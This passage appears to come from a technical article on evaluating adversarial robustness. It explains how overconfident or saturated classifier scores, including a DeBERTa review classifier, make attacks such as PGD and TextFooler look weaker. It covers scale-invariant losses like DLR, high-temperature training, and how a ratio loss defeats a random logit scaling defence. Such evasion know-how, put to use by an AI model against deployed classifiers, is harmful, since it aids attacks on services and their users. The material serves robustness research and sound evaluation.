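In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced this effect on purpose. They trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, then divided its scores by a very small temperature, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. They attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones and measures how the model's confidence changes. This attack doesn't need the gradient, but it relies on those changes to find replacements that bring it closer to a wrong label, and they are very small when confidence is near 100%.

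Raina and colleagues propose two corrections. The attacker can calibrate the model by temperature scaling on clean, labelled examples, or try different temperatures and keep the one at which an attack succeeds most often. In both cases the attacker searches for adversarial examples on the rescaled model and uses them on the original. When rescaling leaves every predicted label unchanged, an example that fools one version also fools the other. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent.

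| Classifier | No correction | Calibrated | Temperature tuned to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82 | – | – |
| The same, made overconfident | 54.35 | 17.82 | 17.82 |
| The same, made underconfident | 20.98 | 21.89 | 17.82 |
| Danskin descent direction | 56.54 | 18.36 | 18.88 |

The overconfident version seemed three times as robust as the original, and calibration removed the whole gain.

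Making the model underconfident misled the attacks less. Its confidence was 50.00007% on clean reviews and 50.00004% on attacked ones, so the scores again gave an attacker almost no information. The effect was clearer with DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters. Accuracy under that attack rose from 20.11% to 32.18%. Calibration barely lowered it, but tuning the temperature to the attack brought it down to 21.98%. Raina and colleagues suggest that calibration works poorly here because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1.

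The classifier in the last row became overconfident without anyone setting a temperature. It was trained with Danskin descent direction, an adversarial training method, and Raina and colleagues traced its overconfidence to a step that normalises gradients during training. Adding this step to other training methods made the resulting classifiers overconfident too, and produced the same false gain in robustness. A researcher could therefore publish such a result in good faith. Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness evaluation include a correction for temperature.

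Calibration takes less computation than the other correction and needs only clean queries, which a company monitoring its service is less likely to notice. However, it requires access to the raw scores. An attacker could also skip the correction and reuse adversarial examples found on an ordinary model. When Raina and colleagues tried this against the Danskin classifier, it lowered accuracy, but by less than their corrections did.

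### Attack losses that ignore scale

Another solution is to give the attack a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The best known is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another word for the scores:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The maximum is over the wrong classes, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is negative when the network classifies the input correctly and positive when it doesn't, so the attacker tries to raise it.

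To see that scale has no effect, replace every score z_i by a·z_i + c, where a is positive. The classes stay in the same order, so the same ones supply the maximum, the highest score and the third-highest. The constant c cancels in both differences, which leaves

−a(z_y − max z_i) / (a(z_(1) − z_(3)))

and a cancels too. Since the loss is the same at every input, so is its gradient, and the attack takes the same steps apart from rounding.

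If the correct class has a score of 8 and two wrong classes have 5 and 2, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 10 leaves the loss at −30/60 = −0.5, but 1 − p_y falls from 0.05 to about 10⁻¹³.

The formula needs at least three classes. With two, an attacker can use the gradient of the score itself. Scaling the score changes the size of this gradient but not its sign, so a PGD attack that uses only the sign takes the same steps at any scale. An attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W) similarly uses the difference between scores.

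Several attacks that ignore scale are part of AutoAttack, which Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe as the standard benchmark for the robustness of neural networks. It combines four attacks. One uses cross-entropy with an automatic step size. Another uses a version of DLR that aims at one chosen wrong class at a time. FAB looks for the nearest point on the boundary, and Square tries random square patches without using gradients at all. Brooks and colleagues also describe an estimate of boundary distance,

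(z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_i‖\*

for any wrong class i. It is the network's counterpart of |s(x)| / ‖w‖\*, and the scale cancels in the same way. It is only an estimate, because it treats the network as linear around the input.

A loss isn't the strongest possible just because it ignores scale. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked networks that others had trained to be robust, in experiments from 2026 reported in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack for one network design at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The first three attacks succeed if they produce any wrong label. The last targets several wrong classes in turn and takes about five to seven times as long.

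| Data set | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | DLR aimed at chosen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.81 |
| SVHN | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.02 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.28 |

Cross-entropy alone overstates accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than five points compared with the slowest attack, and DLR alone by less than one. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR removes most of the remaining overstatement with almost no extra computation. The reverse order works worse than DLR alone. Saturation may not be why cross-entropy does worse, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't measure it. Cross-entropy also pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities, while DLR concentrates on the one with the highest score.

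### Training at a high temperature

The choice of loss matters for a result in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025). They trained image classifiers with the scores divided by a temperature, then tested and attacked them without that division. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Both attacks had an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training temperature | Clean images | PGD | C&W |
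|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

At a training temperature of 100, PGD hardly fools the network at all. C&W still fools it on most images.

Xuan and colleagues explain the result by arguing that training at a high temperature leaves each image about equally far from all the wrong classes inside the network. An attack that accepts any wrong label is then pulled towards all of them at once and makes no progress. Their measurements do show more even distances at higher temperatures, up to a point. They also claim that the gradient carries little information about moving away from the correct class when p_y is close to 1. This can be true because of rounding, but not in exact arithmetic, where the coefficient of the correct class, 1 − p_y, always equals those of all the wrong classes combined.

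Saturation is another possible explanation, inferred from the published figures and the gradient formula rather than reported by Xuan and colleagues. A network that trains with its scores divided by 100 can fit the data by making them about 100 times as large. Without the division, those scores would saturate the softmax. Raina and colleagues observed the first part of this in text classifiers, where a high training temperature pushed the scores of different classes further apart.

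The sudden jump between temperatures of 10 and 30 fits this explanation. Suppose training brings the gap between the two highest scores to 5 after dividing by the temperature, which gives a confidence of about 99%. At a training temperature of 10, the undivided gap is 50 and the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻²². Single precision can store that number, so PGD still has a direction to follow. At 30, the gap is 150 and the probability is about 10⁻⁶⁵, which rounds to zero. Every term of the gradient is then zero and the attack can't move. Xuan and colleagues find that PGD barely changes the scores of networks trained at high temperatures. The real gaps may differ from the 5 assumed here.

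C&W works on score differences, so saturation should affect it much less than PGD, and its results do change much less. On CIFAR-100, a transformer network's accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 86.99% as the training temperature rose from 1 to 100, while its accuracy under C&W stayed at about 32%. The C&W figures aren't a reliable measure of robustness either. At a temperature of 1, ResNet50 had 19.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under C&W but 0% under PGD, so C&W was missing many adversarial examples. The rise in ResNet50's C&W accuracy to 37.32% may partly reflect greater robustness, or C&W may have missed more adversarial examples.

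Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't resist attacks aimed at a chosen class, which they attribute to the attack no longer being pulled in several directions. Saturation predicts the same outcome, because an attack aimed at class t raises p_t, and the corresponding factor, 1 − p_t, is close to 1 when the network is sure of the correct class. The failure therefore favours neither explanation, but it undermines the claim of robustness, because an image assigned to a chosen wrong class is still misclassified. Xuan and colleagues don't count DLR and FAB as attacks that accept any wrong label, because both pick their own target, but a real attacker could do the same.

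Repeating the PGD attack with each network's scores divided by its training temperature would distinguish between the two explanations. Accuracy should fall sharply if saturation is responsible, but stay high if the cause is the even spacing of the classes, because dividing the scores doesn't bring any wrong class closer than the others. A DLR attack aimed at each class in turn would give a better estimate of how robust the labels are, whichever explanation is correct.

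High training temperatures may still help. Accuracy on images with natural corruptions rose from 72.53% at a temperature of 1 to 74.93% at 30. This test involves no attack, so saturation can't affect it. Raina and colleagues trained film-review classifiers at a temperature of 200 and calibrated them before attacking. Accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for the same method at the normal temperature, and clean accuracy fell by one point. They suggest that larger differences between scores make a label harder to change. Larger differences can't be the whole reason, because multiplying a trained network's scores also enlarges the differences without changing any label.

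### Scaling the scores at random

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a defence based on this effect. It multiplies all of a network's scores by a random positive number, drawn again for each query, which leaves labels and accuracy unchanged. The defence is meant for attackers who can't see inside the network and must rely on the scores it returns. When the confidence drops, such an attacker can't tell whether the last change to the image helped or the random number was small.

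With random numbers between 0.5 and 1,000, the success rate of the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 100% to 43.05%. When Dashtbani and colleagues let the attacker send each image ten times and average the results, the attack still succeeded on only 42.53% of images. With a narrower range, from 0.5 to 10, averaging raised the success rate from 40.48% to 55.48%.

An attacker can remove a random number that multiplies every score in the same answer by averaging over many queries, but a ratio such as DLR removes it in one, by the proof above. If the network's scores are 8, 5 and 2 and the random number is 3, the attacker receives 24, 15 and 6, and the ratio is still −0.5. This should weaken the defence considerably, at least where the service returns raw scores, as Dashtbani and colleagues assume. If it returned only probabilities, the attacker could use their logarithms equally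 well until large random numbers rounded some of the probabilities to 0 or 1.

Dashtbani and colleagues defeated a similar defence, which reshapes the returned scores to lead attackers in the wrong direction. The Square attack succeeded against it 45.80% of the time, and 81.42% once they made the attack reverse direction whenever it got stuck. They acknowledge that random scaling has limited effect on attackers who use only the labels, and that it offers no guarantee. It can still help a service that limits queries, since label-only attacks need many more of them. But every adversarial example for the original network still fools the defended one, and the distance to the boundary hasn't changed.
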